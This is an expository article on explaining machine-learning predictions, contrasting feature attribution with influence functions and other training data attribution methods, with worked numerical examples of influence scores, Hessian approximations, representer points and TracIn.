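# Influence functions and example-based explanations compared with feature attribution

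## What does an explanation by input features leave out?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, into an output, such as a label or a number. Engineers choose its general form, and a computer then uses examples to set its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large neural network has billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for explaining a finished model's outputs.

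Feature attribution explains a prediction by scoring how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to the model's output. Example-based explanation uses other examples, such as training images that shaped the model or past patients whose records the model represents in nearly the same way. Feature attribution is much more common, but Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) object in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* that its scores don't explain why the model relies on some features and not others. Whether that objection is fair depends on what training does to a model.

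### How training turns examples into parameters

Take a model that predicts house prices from floor area in square metres and number of rooms. Suppose it computes, in thousands of euros,

price = 3 × area + 20 × rooms + 50.

The numbers 3, 20 and 50 are its parameters, and the first two are weights because each multiplies an input. For a house of 100 square metres with four rooms, the prediction is 300 + 80 + 50 = 430.

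Now suppose the house actually sold for 450. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. A common choice for prices is the squared error, which here is 20² = 400. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The entries are −4,000 for the weight on area, −160 for the weight on rooms and −40 for the constant. All three are negative, so slightly increasing any parameter would lower the loss, and the same increase would lower it by far the most if applied to the weight on area. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many thousands of times with other examples.

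The weights depend on all the sales in the training data. Training reduces the average loss over these examples, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write as (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where z₁ to zₙ are the training examples and θ stands for all the parameters. Different examples are fit best by different parameters, so the final parameters are a compromise. With other sales in the training data, the weights of 3 and 20 would have been different.

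Neural networks follow the same procedure with far more parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it. The vector of values that the network computes before its output layer is the input's latent representation. In many networks the last step is linear, so the output is a weighted sum of latent values, just as the price above is a weighted sum of area and rooms. Two photographs with nearly the same latent representation will therefore get nearly the same output, even if they differ in almost every pixel.

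### Feature attribution

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the credit or blame for a prediction among the features. For a linear model, according to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), practitioners regularly inspect the product of each weight and its input value, which for the house above gives 300 for area and 80 for rooms.

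Every score of this kind depends on a choice of reference point, even in this simple case. The 300 for area compares the house with one that has no floor area, which is an odd comparison. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that its method, applied to a linear model whose inputs vary independently, gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the average house has 90 square metres and five rooms, area now scores 3 × 10 = 30 and rooms score 20 × (−1) = −20. These add up to 10, the difference between the prediction of 430 and the 420 predicted for an average house. The score for rooms has changed from 80 to −20, although the house and the model are the same.

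More complicated models have no single weight per input, and the best-known methods get round this in different ways.

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many altered copies of the input (with words deleted, or patches of an image greyed out), records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, whose weights are the scores.
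- SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, adds the features one after another, measures how the expected output changes with each addition, and averages over all possible orders.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual one, and accumulates the gradient of the output with respect to each feature along the way.

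Integrated Gradients uses the gradient with respect to the input and holds the parameters fixed, while training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters and holds the examples fixed. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish feature attribution, which examines a model at the time of use without changing its parameters, from data attribution, which goes back to training. Both kinds of attribution use largely the same mathematical tools.

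The methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs can change from their baselines assigns half to each. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The differences can be large on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Each score is still correct relative to its own assumptions, but a reader has to know what those assumptions are.

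### The finished model and its history

Even if the scores are beyond dispute, they describe the finished model and leave out what in the training data made it that way. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that the words behind one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The reason lay in the training data, where "Posting" occurs in 22% of the examples and 99% of those examples belong to the atheism class. No feature score contains this fact, so the researchers had to go back to the training set to find it. That is easy enough for a word but much harder for, say, a texture in the background of a photograph.

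Anyone who sees "Posting" at the top of the list has grounds to distrust the classifier, and removing the word from the inputs requires no further explanation. But the list does not show which training examples gave the word its weight.

Feature attributions leave out the influence of training examples by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require any attribution method to give identical attributions to two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs, a condition they call implementation invariance. This is sensible, because credit for an output should not depend on how the function was programmed. But it also means that two house-price models with the same weights must receive the same attributions, even if they were trained on entirely different sales. Some feature attributions do use training data, for example to compute the average house above, but there it serves as a standard of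 comparison. Lundberg and Lee also describe an older method, Shapley regression values, that retrains the model with a feature left out, but never with an example left out. In *Instance explanations* (2022), lecture slides for a course on explainable AI, Covert and Lee describe explanations by features as holding out columns of a data table and explanations by training examples as holding out rows.

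Koh and Liang observed in 2017 that earlier work had explained predictions in terms of a fixed model. They asked instead, "how can we explain where the model came from?"

### Two kinds of explanation by example

Training data attribution methods score training examples by their causal effect on the trained model. They address a counterfactual question: what would the model do if it had not been trained on this example? The most direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and measuring what changes. Doing this for each of a million examples is impractical, so researchers have devised ways to estimate the result. The best known is the influence function, which uses calculus to avoid retraining. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) summarizes the aim of training data attribution as one question: "What is each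 training instance's effect on a model?"

An explanation by resemblance identifies the cases that the model treats like this one. It retrieves the cases whose latent representations lie closest to that of the query, the example whose prediction needs explaining. SimplEx, the method of Crabbé and colleagues, refines this idea by rebuilding the query's representation as a mixture of reference cases, which need not come from the training data. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that a doctor might want to understand a risk model in terms of patients they know. Such an explanation can include a patient who arrived after training ended, even though that patient had no effect on the model.

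A training example can also influence a prediction without resembling the input. If someone entered a castle into the house-price data with a zero missing from its price, it could distort the weights on area and rooms, and with them the predicted prices of ordinary flats all over the city. Koh and Liang found a less contrived mismatch between similarity and influence in a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, many of the harmful training images, those whose removal would lower the loss on the test image, were also 7s. A search for similar images with the same label would have presented them as support.

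Influence functions and retrieval by similarity will in many cases select much the same examples. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to a text message that a classifier had correctly marked as spam, and the four most influential training messages were all very similar to one another. They objected that a user learns little from this except that similar texts were labelled "spam". Retrieval by similarity might well have produced the same four messages, but it would have supported a weaker claim, because similarity alone does not establish that the prediction would change without those messages.

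In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) describe a network that misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training cases in its latent space look like 6s but are labelled 0, and Keane and Kenny conclude that the network errs because the query resembles these cases. This diagnosis is very plausible, and the retrieved cases are worth inspecting. But it is a causal claim based on resemblance, and to confirm it someone would have to correct the labels and retrain the network.

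### Origins in statistics and case-based reasoning

The causal kind began in statistics, out of concern that a few observations can distort an estimate. If five houses sell for 400, 410, 420, 430 and 1,340, their mean price is 600. Removing the last house lowers the mean to 415 but lowers the median only from 420 to 415. Robust statistics studies how much estimates depend on such observations and looks for estimates that, like the median, change little without them.

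*The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, starts from the jackknife, a standard procedure that omits one observation, recomputes the estimate and repeats this for every observation. Omitting an observation gives it a weight of zero. Jaeckel proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the reduction shrinks to zero. For the five houses, the rate of change in that limit implies that removing the last house should lower the mean by 148, while the true drop is 185. In a sample of five thousand houses, the estimate would be almost exact. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) developed the underlying concept, the influence curve, which it describes as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator".

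Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, brought the question to models that predict. Cook's distance adds up the squared changes in all of a regression's predictions when one case is left out, and then scales the sum. Covert and Lee give a form of it that requires no refitting:

Dᵢ = eᵢ² / (d s²) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²

In this formula, eᵢ is the model's error on the case, d is the number of parameters and s² is the normalised mean squared error. The leverage of the case, hᵢ, is how far its prediction moves when its recorded outcome moves by one unit. A case is therefore influential when the model fits it badly and its inputs are unusual enough to give it leverage. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few such cases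 more than the overall relationships between the variables. Koh and Liang brought this work into modern machine learning. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) calls tracing model behaviour to training data "a major industry" in the field.

The other kind descends from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI whose systems solve a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and adapting their solutions. Such a system can offer the retrieved cases as its justification. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 papers for systems in which a neural network makes a prediction and a case-based system explains it. They found 21, the earliest from 1999. In the same year, Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a neural network's predictions of death from pneumonia by measuring the distance between a patient's hidden-layer values and those of every training case. The paper reported no trials with users.

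The closest case is also not always the most useful one to show. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, note that a user shown only the nearest neighbour may not see why it is relevant. A few years earlier, they had altered a query's features, recorded the network's outputs and fitted a linear model to them to decide which features should count most in the search for similar cases. LIME later used much the same method, but presented the linear model's weights as the explanation and left out the similar cases.

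## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one training example?

Like Jaeckel's version of the jackknife, an influence function changes an example's weight slightly instead of deleting the example. Calculus then gives the rate at which the trained parameters change with that weight. Multiplying this rate by the example's full weight estimates how deleting the example would change the parameters. The calculation uses only derivatives at the model's existing parameters.

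### From a small extra weight to a score

Write R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) for the average loss over the n training examples, and θ̂ for the parameters that minimise it. Koh and Liang add a small weight ε to one example z, so that training now minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Each example already has a weight of 1/n in R, so ε = −1/n removes z completely.

At a minimum the gradient is zero. If the extra weight moves the parameters from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, then

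∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. This condition is exact, but for most models it has no convenient solution. When ε is small, however, Δ is small too, and each gradient is close to its value at θ̂ plus a correction proportional to Δ. For R the correction is HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss curves upwards in each direction. The condition becomes

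∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ ≈ 0.

Two of these terms drop out. ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ minimises R, and ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ is negligible because it multiplies two small quantities. That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ̂), and therefore

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

For removal, ε is −1/n, the minus signs cancel, and the estimated parameter change is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

By the chain rule, a small change in the parameters alters the loss on a query q by the dot product of that change with the gradient of the query's loss. The influence score of z for q is therefore

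(1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive score means that removing z should raise the query's loss, so z is helpful, and a negative score means z is harmful. Koh and Liang's formula omits the factor 1/n and has the opposite sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to z. Both conventions are in use, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which one each source uses.

Koh and Liang concede that their derivation is not fully rigorous. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) justifies the expansion with the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which the solution of an equation changes smoothly as a quantity in the equation changes. Here the equation is the optimality condition, the quantity is ε, and the theorem requires H to have an inverse.

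### A worked example with three points

A simple example is a model that predicts y = θx, where the only parameter, θ, is the slope of a line through the origin. The loss is half the squared error, ½(y − θx)², and the training data are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). Least squares gives a slope of Σxy / Σx² = 23/14, or about 1.643. The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the line with slope 1, so (3, 6) raises the slope above 1.

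The gradient of the loss on an example is −x(y − θx). At x = 3 the line predicts 4.929, which is 1.071 too low, so the gradient for (3, 6) is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 14/3. The estimated effect of removing (3, 6) is then

(1/3) × (3/14) × (−3.214) = −0.230.

In fact the slope falls by 0.643, because the remaining points fit a slope of exactly 1. For (1, 1), the same calculation gives a rise of 0.046, and the true rise is 0.049.

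Now let the query be (2, 2). The line predicts 3.286 there, the loss is 0.827, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the slope is 2.571. The score of (3, 6) for this query is 2.571 × (−0.2296) = −0.590, so the example is harmful. Retraining without it lowers the query's loss from 0.827 to zero.

| Example removed | Leverage | Change in slope, estimated | Change in slope, true | Change in query's loss, estimated | Change in query's loss, true |
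|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.046 | +0.049 | +0.118 | +0.132 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.184 | +0.257 | +0.472 | +0.793 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −0.230 | −0.643 | −0.590 | −0.827 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but some are much too small. The estimated changes in the query's loss add up to zero, as they do for any model at its minimum, because the gradients of the training examples cancel out there. The scores therefore do not divide the prediction or the loss among the examples.

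### Why removal has a larger effect than the estimate

In this model, the true change in slope equals the estimate divided by one minus the point's leverage. The leverage of (3, 6) is 9/14, because raising the 6 to 7 would raise the slope by 3/14 and the height of the line at x = 3 by 9/14. Dividing the estimate of −0.230 by 5/14 gives −0.643, and dividing the estimate of 0.046 by 13/14 gives 0.049. The correction comes from classical regression diagnostics, where leverage also appears in Cook's distance. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) quotes Cook and Weisberg's exact deletion formula from 1982, which contains the same divisor.

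The discrepancy comes from the neglected term ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ. Removing (3, 6) also removes its contribution to the Hessian, which falls from 14/3 to 5/3. This makes the slope much more sensitive to changes in weight, but the estimate uses 14/3 throughout. If (3, 6) loses only a tenth of its weight, the slope changes by −0.0245, close to the estimate of −0.0230. As its weight approaches zero, the slope changes almost eight times as fast per unit of weight removed as it did at the start.

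Geertsema and Geertsema picture the estimate another way: to first order, deleting an example has the same effect as moving its outcome onto the fitted line. Replacing (3, 6) with (3, 4.929) and refitting gives a slope of 1.413, a change of exactly −0.230, which matches the estimate. However, the replaced point remains in the data and keeps the line near its old height at x = 3, while deleting the point removes this constraint.

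The estimate is therefore least accurate for the examples with the most leverage, which are often the ones that matter most. In linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The correction is negligible for most examples when there are ten parameters and ten thousand examples, but it becomes large for most of them as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples.

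A more accurate alternative is the Newton step, which replaces H with the Hessian of the remaining data. For a line fitted by squared error, it is exact because the loss is quadratic. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Pregibon noticed in 1981 how accurate the Newton step is for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label from a weighted sum of the inputs. In linear and logistic regression, the Newton step does not need a new matrix inversion for every example, because it equals the influence estimate divided by one minus the leverage. This division always increases the size of the estimate, which helps explain why influence functions tend to underestimate the effects of removal.

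Rescaling corrects the parameter change but not the chain-rule step, which is also an approximation. Multiplying the true change in slope, −0.643, by the query's gradient of 2.571 predicts that the loss on (2, 2) will fall by 1.653, but the loss was only 0.827 and cannot go below zero. The unscaled score of −0.590 is closer to the true change only because its two errors partly cancel. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so for a given parameter change the chain-rule step overstates decreases in loss and understates increases. In this example, evaluating the loss at the corrected slope of 1 gives the correct change.

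The errors compound in estimates of an example's effect on its own loss. Removing (3, 6) raises the loss on (3, 6) by 3.926, but the influence estimate is 0.738, and the Newton step followed by the same chain rule gives 2.066. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows that in linear and logistic regression, as the leverage h approaches 1, the ratio of the estimated change to the true change shrinks like (1 − h)² for the influence estimate and like 1 − h for the Newton step.

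### What the three factors contribute

The first factor in the score is the training example's gradient, which is large when the model fits the example badly. For squared error, the gradient contains the residual, the difference between the recorded and predicted outcomes. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang's formula contains the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. All else equal, an example the model gets wrong with 90% confidence has 90 times the influence of one it gets right with 99% confidence. Outliers and mislabelled examples therefore often have high scores. When Koh and Liang left this factor out of their comparison of handwritten 1s and 7s, they overestimated the influence of many training images.

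For squared error and logistic loss, Geertsema and Geertsema prove that an example's influence on a prediction equals the residual multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to the example's recorded outcome. In the worked example, the slope rises by 3/14 for each unit added to the recorded outcome of 6, and the residual is 15/14, so the influence on the slope is about 0.230.

An example that lies exactly on the fitted line therefore scores zero for every query. This score is correct because deleting the example would not move the line. Changing its outcome would, however, so a low influence score is not evidence that an example's label is unimportant. Geertsema and Geertsema tested this on a model of Californian house prices by estimating how its predictions would change if the values at the data set's upper cap were 5% to 50% higher. Their measure, which leaves out the residual, matched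 retraining almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98), while influence scores reached an R² of at most 0.27.

The inverse Hessian magnifies an example's effect in directions that the training data constrain only weakly. Suppose almost every house in the house-price data has four rooms. Raising the weight on rooms by 1 and lowering the constant by 4 then leaves almost every prediction unchanged, so the training loss hardly curves in that direction. A rare house with ten rooms can therefore move the parameters far in that direction. A gradient of the same size would move them little in a direction that thousands of ordinary sales constrain. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another, equal gradients move the parameters a thousand times further in the flatter direction.

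Leaving out the inverse Hessian can reverse the sign of a score. In Koh and Liang's comparison of 1s and 7s, omitting it made every training image with the query's label appear helpful, including the 7s that were harmful, and every other image appear harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative.

Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, compare the effect of the inverse Hessian to the way search engines give rare words more weight than common ones. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and measured how similar their gradients were in OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The gradients of unrelated sentences were more similar without the inverse Hessian than with it. Klochkov and Liu suggest that directions of high curvature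 represent general features of language, such as sentence structure, and that the inverse Hessian suppresses these in favour of specific content. Twenty sentences are limited evidence for this interpretation, though it is mathematically certain that the inverse Hessian suppresses directions of high curvature.

The last factor, the query's gradient, accounts for how much the parameter changes matter for the prediction in question. The change in slope is the same for every query, but it shifts the prediction at x = 10 ten times as much as the prediction at x = 1. If the model predicts the query perfectly, the gradient of the query's squared-error loss is zero, so every training example scores zero. Explaining the prediction can then be more informative than explaining the loss. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) defines the influence function for any measurement of the model on the query, which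 only requires replacing the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of that measurement.

### How to compute the score without the Hessian

For a model with p parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. A network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The score does not require the whole inverse, however. It requires only one vector,

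s = H⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ̂),

which is the solution of the equation Hs = ∇L(q, θ̂).

Several methods can solve this equation using only products of H with vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move in the direction v. A program can approximate it by computing the gradient at θ̂ and at a point slightly further along v, then dividing the difference by the distance. A method Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes Hv exactly, and for one training example it takes about as much computation as a gradient. Neither way of computing Hv requires storing H.

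Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving large systems of equations, finds s by minimizing the function ½sᵀHs − sᵀ∇L(q, θ̂), which is bowl-shaped and has its lowest point at the required s. The method moves towards that point in steps, each chosen so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it needs at most p steps, and Koh and Liang report that far fewer usually give a good approximation. But each step requires one product with H, which involves going through all the training data, and this is slow for large data sets.

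The alternative is a stochastic recursion called LiSSA. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, devised it to speed up training, and Koh and Liang adapted it to influence functions. It starts from the series

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …,

which holds for any number a between 0 and 1. In the three-point example the Hessian is 14/3, so it first has to be scaled down. Multiplying by 0.1 gives a = 0.467. The sum can be built up by starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 1 − a and adding 1, which produces 1, 1.533, 1.818 and so on. After ten terms the result is 2.139, and the exact value of 1/a is 2.143. Scaling back by 0.1 gives the inverse of 14/3.

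The same series works for matrices whose curvatures all lie between 0 and 1. Starting from the query's gradient, the recursion is

new s = ∇L(q, θ̂) + (I − H) × old s,

where I is the identity matrix. To save time, LiSSA replaces H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example, or of a small batch. The average over many draws is H, so the random errors tend to cancel. On a set of 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps ten times over and averaged the results. They obtained an accurate s without even using every training example.

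For larger models, how well the recursion works depends on the step size, the batch size and the number of steps. Klochkov and Liu show that the recursion is equivalent to running stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, on the bowl-shaped function. The step size must be small enough for the direction of highest curvature. The batches must be large enough, or the recursion may fail to converge however long it runs. They recommend at least 100 images per batch and 150 steps for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and at least 50 words or word fragments per batch and 1,000 steps for Llama-1, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

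The recursion converges most slowly in directions of low curvature. If the scaled curvature in a direction is 0.001, 1,000 steps still leave 37% of the error there. The inverse Hessian also magnifies these directions most. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on two datasets of small images that discarding these directions made the scores agree less well with retraining. Their method, ASTRA, uses a rough approximation of the inverse Hessian to even out the curvatures before the recursion starts. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the plain recursion can need thousands.

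One solve is enough to score every training example for a given query. In the three-point example, s for the query (2, 2) is (3/14) × 2.571 = 0.551. Multiplying it by the training examples' gradients, which are 0.643, 2.571 and −3.214, and dividing by 3 gives the scores 0.118, 0.472 and −0.590. Scoring a million training examples this way takes one solve and a million dot products. Solving for H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂) instead would give the same scores but require a separate solve for each example.

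The blog post *Influence functions* points out that only the query's gradient depends on the query, so the training gradients can in principle be stored and reused. For a large model, though, they take an enormous amount of space, so people usually recompute them. This requires a pass through the entire training set for each batch of queries, which Wang and colleagues note can be a substantial part of the total computation.

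When the queries outnumber the training examples of interest, it makes sense to do most of the computation once per training example instead of once per query. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, consider a company that pays publishers according to how much their texts contribute to each of billions of answers. For each training example, they continue training for a few steps with its weight slightly raised, and again with it slightly lowered. These steps add up the same series as LiSSA, so the difference between the two sets of parameters approximates the effect of the example's weight. Scoring a new query then requires only running the model on it once with each set of parameters, without computing gradients.

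### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Linear regression meets these conditions if the data determine all the parameters, and logistic regression meets them with a penalty on large weights, but neural networks generally do not.

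The formula does not require the loss to be strictly convex. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls it a prevalent misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. If the loss has several minima, the formula predicts how the minimum that training found will shift, provided the loss rises in every direction around it. But a network retrained from random parameters may end up in a different minimum, and the formula does not predict that.

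A loss with a kink has no second derivative at the kink. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use for classification, is max(0, 1 − m), where m is large and positive when the model is confidently right. The loss falls in a straight line until m reaches 1, then stays at zero. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the kink. Koh and Liang found that influence scores computed from this second derivative were much too large. They kept the trained model but computed the scores with a smooth approximation, t × log(1 + exp((1 − m)/t)), which approaches the hinge as t shrinks. With t = 0.001, the scores closely matched the effects of retraining under the original loss.

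Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, to save time or avoid overfitting, so ∇R(θ̂) is not zero. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum this adds the same constant to the estimated parameter change for every example, so comparisons between examples remain meaningful. Bae and colleagues argue that the influence estimate may be preferable to retraining in this case, because retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to understand the example, but less so if the aim is to predict what a new training run would produce.

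The most serious difficulty is that the Hessian may have no inverse. Suppose the slope in the three-point example is the product of two parameters, a and b. The data fix the product at 1.643, but doubling a and halving b leaves the product unchanged, so the loss is flat in one direction and the Hessian has no inverse. Networks with more parameters than training examples have many such directions. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, which gives the Hessian negative eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the curvature in one of the Hessian's principal directions).

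The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which makes the calculation possible. With a and b equal and λ = 0.01, the estimated effect of removing (3, 6) on the slope is −0.2294, almost the same as the −0.2296 in the original model.

The damping term λ is not harmless in general, because it has to exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature of H, and Klochkov and Liu note that negative curvatures in real networks are not necessarily small. Many researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed by treating the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters near θ̂. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative curvature, so any positive λ makes it invertible.

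Damping also changes what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ̂‖² to the loss, where ‖θ − θ̂‖ is the distance from the trained parameters. The damped score estimates what would happen if the model adjusted to an example's removal while being held near its current parameters. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reaches the same interpretation from probability theory, with λ setting how strongly a distribution over parameters is concentrated around the trained ones.

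If λ is very small, the solution is unstable or takes too long to compute. A larger λ helps with this but can distort the estimate. It has little effect in directions where the curvature is far above λ. Where the curvature is far below λ, the formula divides the gradient by roughly λ, which suppresses the weakly constrained directions that the inverse Hessian is supposed to magnify. In the three-point example, λ = 1 shrinks the estimate for (3, 6) from −0.230 to −0.189. If λ is very large, the inverse Hessian stops mattering, and the score becomes proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that agreement with retraining often rises to a single peak as λ increases and then declines.

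Wang and colleagues show that stopping LiSSA after J steps of size α adds damping, with roughly the same effect as increasing λ by 1/(αJ). With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this adds 0.1, which may be far more than the λ that the user chose. Klochkov and Liu's modest step counts for language models depend on using a λ of 5. By their formula, a λ a hundred times smaller would take about a hundred times as many steps.

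## What other ways are there to score training examples?

Influence functions use the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of computation to apply and, for neural networks, usually requires damping that changes the score. Several other methods avoid it or replace it with something easier to compute, but most of them measure something other than the effect of removing one example.

### Dividing the output among the training examples

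In the three-point example, the influence scores for the query's loss add up to zero. Representer points, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add up to the model's output. The method treats the last layer as a linear model whose inputs are the values in the latent representation. If r(x) is the latent representation of x, the output for a query q is

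output(q) = Σ αᵢ r(xᵢ)ᵀ r(q), where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) × ∂L(zᵢ)/∂output(xᵢ).

The derivative reflects the model's error on the training example. If the loss is half the squared error, αᵢ is the residual divided by 2λn. A training example therefore contributes a lot to the output if the model fits it badly and represents it similarly to the query.

The formula holds only if training included an L2 regularisation penalty, λ‖W‖², on the last layer's weights W and reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. There, the gradient of the penalty, 2λW, cancels the average gradient of the loss. Each example adds its error times its latent representation to that average, so W must be a weighted sum of the training examples' representations. Multiplying this sum by r(q) gives each example's share. Without the penalty, the zero-gradient equation would have no separate W term to solve for.

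Adding a penalty with λ = 1/6 to the three-point example lowers the slope to 1.533, so the prediction at x = 2 is 3.07. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) contribute shares of −1.07, −4.27 and 8.40 to this prediction. These shares do not estimate the effect of removing a point. Giving (3, 6) zero weight lowers the prediction by 1.4, although its share is 8.40.

Few networks are trained with exactly this penalty, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with it to reproduce the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the refitting took about 7 seconds. Scoring all the training images for one query then took 0.10 seconds on average, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. In another experiment, a network mistook 12 of 181 test images of antelopes for deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those with the most negative shares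 in the "antelope" output. These four images showed antelopes but were labeled as other animals, such as zebras or elephants.

The decomposition also connects example-based explanation with feature attribution. The gradient of the output with respect to the query's pixels is a simple feature attribution, and differentiating both sides of the formula splits this gradient into one pixel map per training image. For a photograph of a zebra, the overall map highlighted the head, and the map for the training image with the clearest face highlighted it most strongly.

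The main weakness is that the shares depend on λ. Dividing λ by ten in the three-point example hardly changes the prediction, which becomes 3.26, but raises the share of (3, 6) from 8.4 to 66. Sui, Wu and Sanner found the same sensitivity in a CIFAR-10 network in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (2021), where different values of λ produced different top images for the same query. They also found that all queries with the same predicted class received nearly the same ranking, because the training example's error and representation outweighed the small differences between queries. Their own version drops the penalty and uses the Hessian of the last layer. It ranks the training images differently for each query, but they acknowledge that it is very similar to an influence function. Both versions also ignore what the earlier layers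 learned from each example. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out this limitation for the original.

### Following the training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed crediting each example with what happened when training used it. In the ideal form of their method, TracIn, the score of z for q is the total reduction in the query's loss over all the training steps that used z:

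Σ [L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁)], over the steps t that used z.

TracIn's scores add up to the total reduction in the query's loss over training. Sundararajan worked on both TracIn and Integrated Gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn the Integrated Gradients of training examples, since both methods divide a total change among the steps of a path.

Suppose training on the three points starts with a slope of 0 and uses each point once, in order, with a step size of 0.1. The query is (2, 2), whose loss is 2 at the start. The step for (1, 1) lowers this loss by 0.38 and the step for (2, 2) lowers it by 1.04, but the step for (3, 6) overshoots and raises it by 0.85. If training uses the points in reverse order, (3, 6) comes first and lowers the loss by 0.72, so whether an example helps or harms can depend on the order of training.

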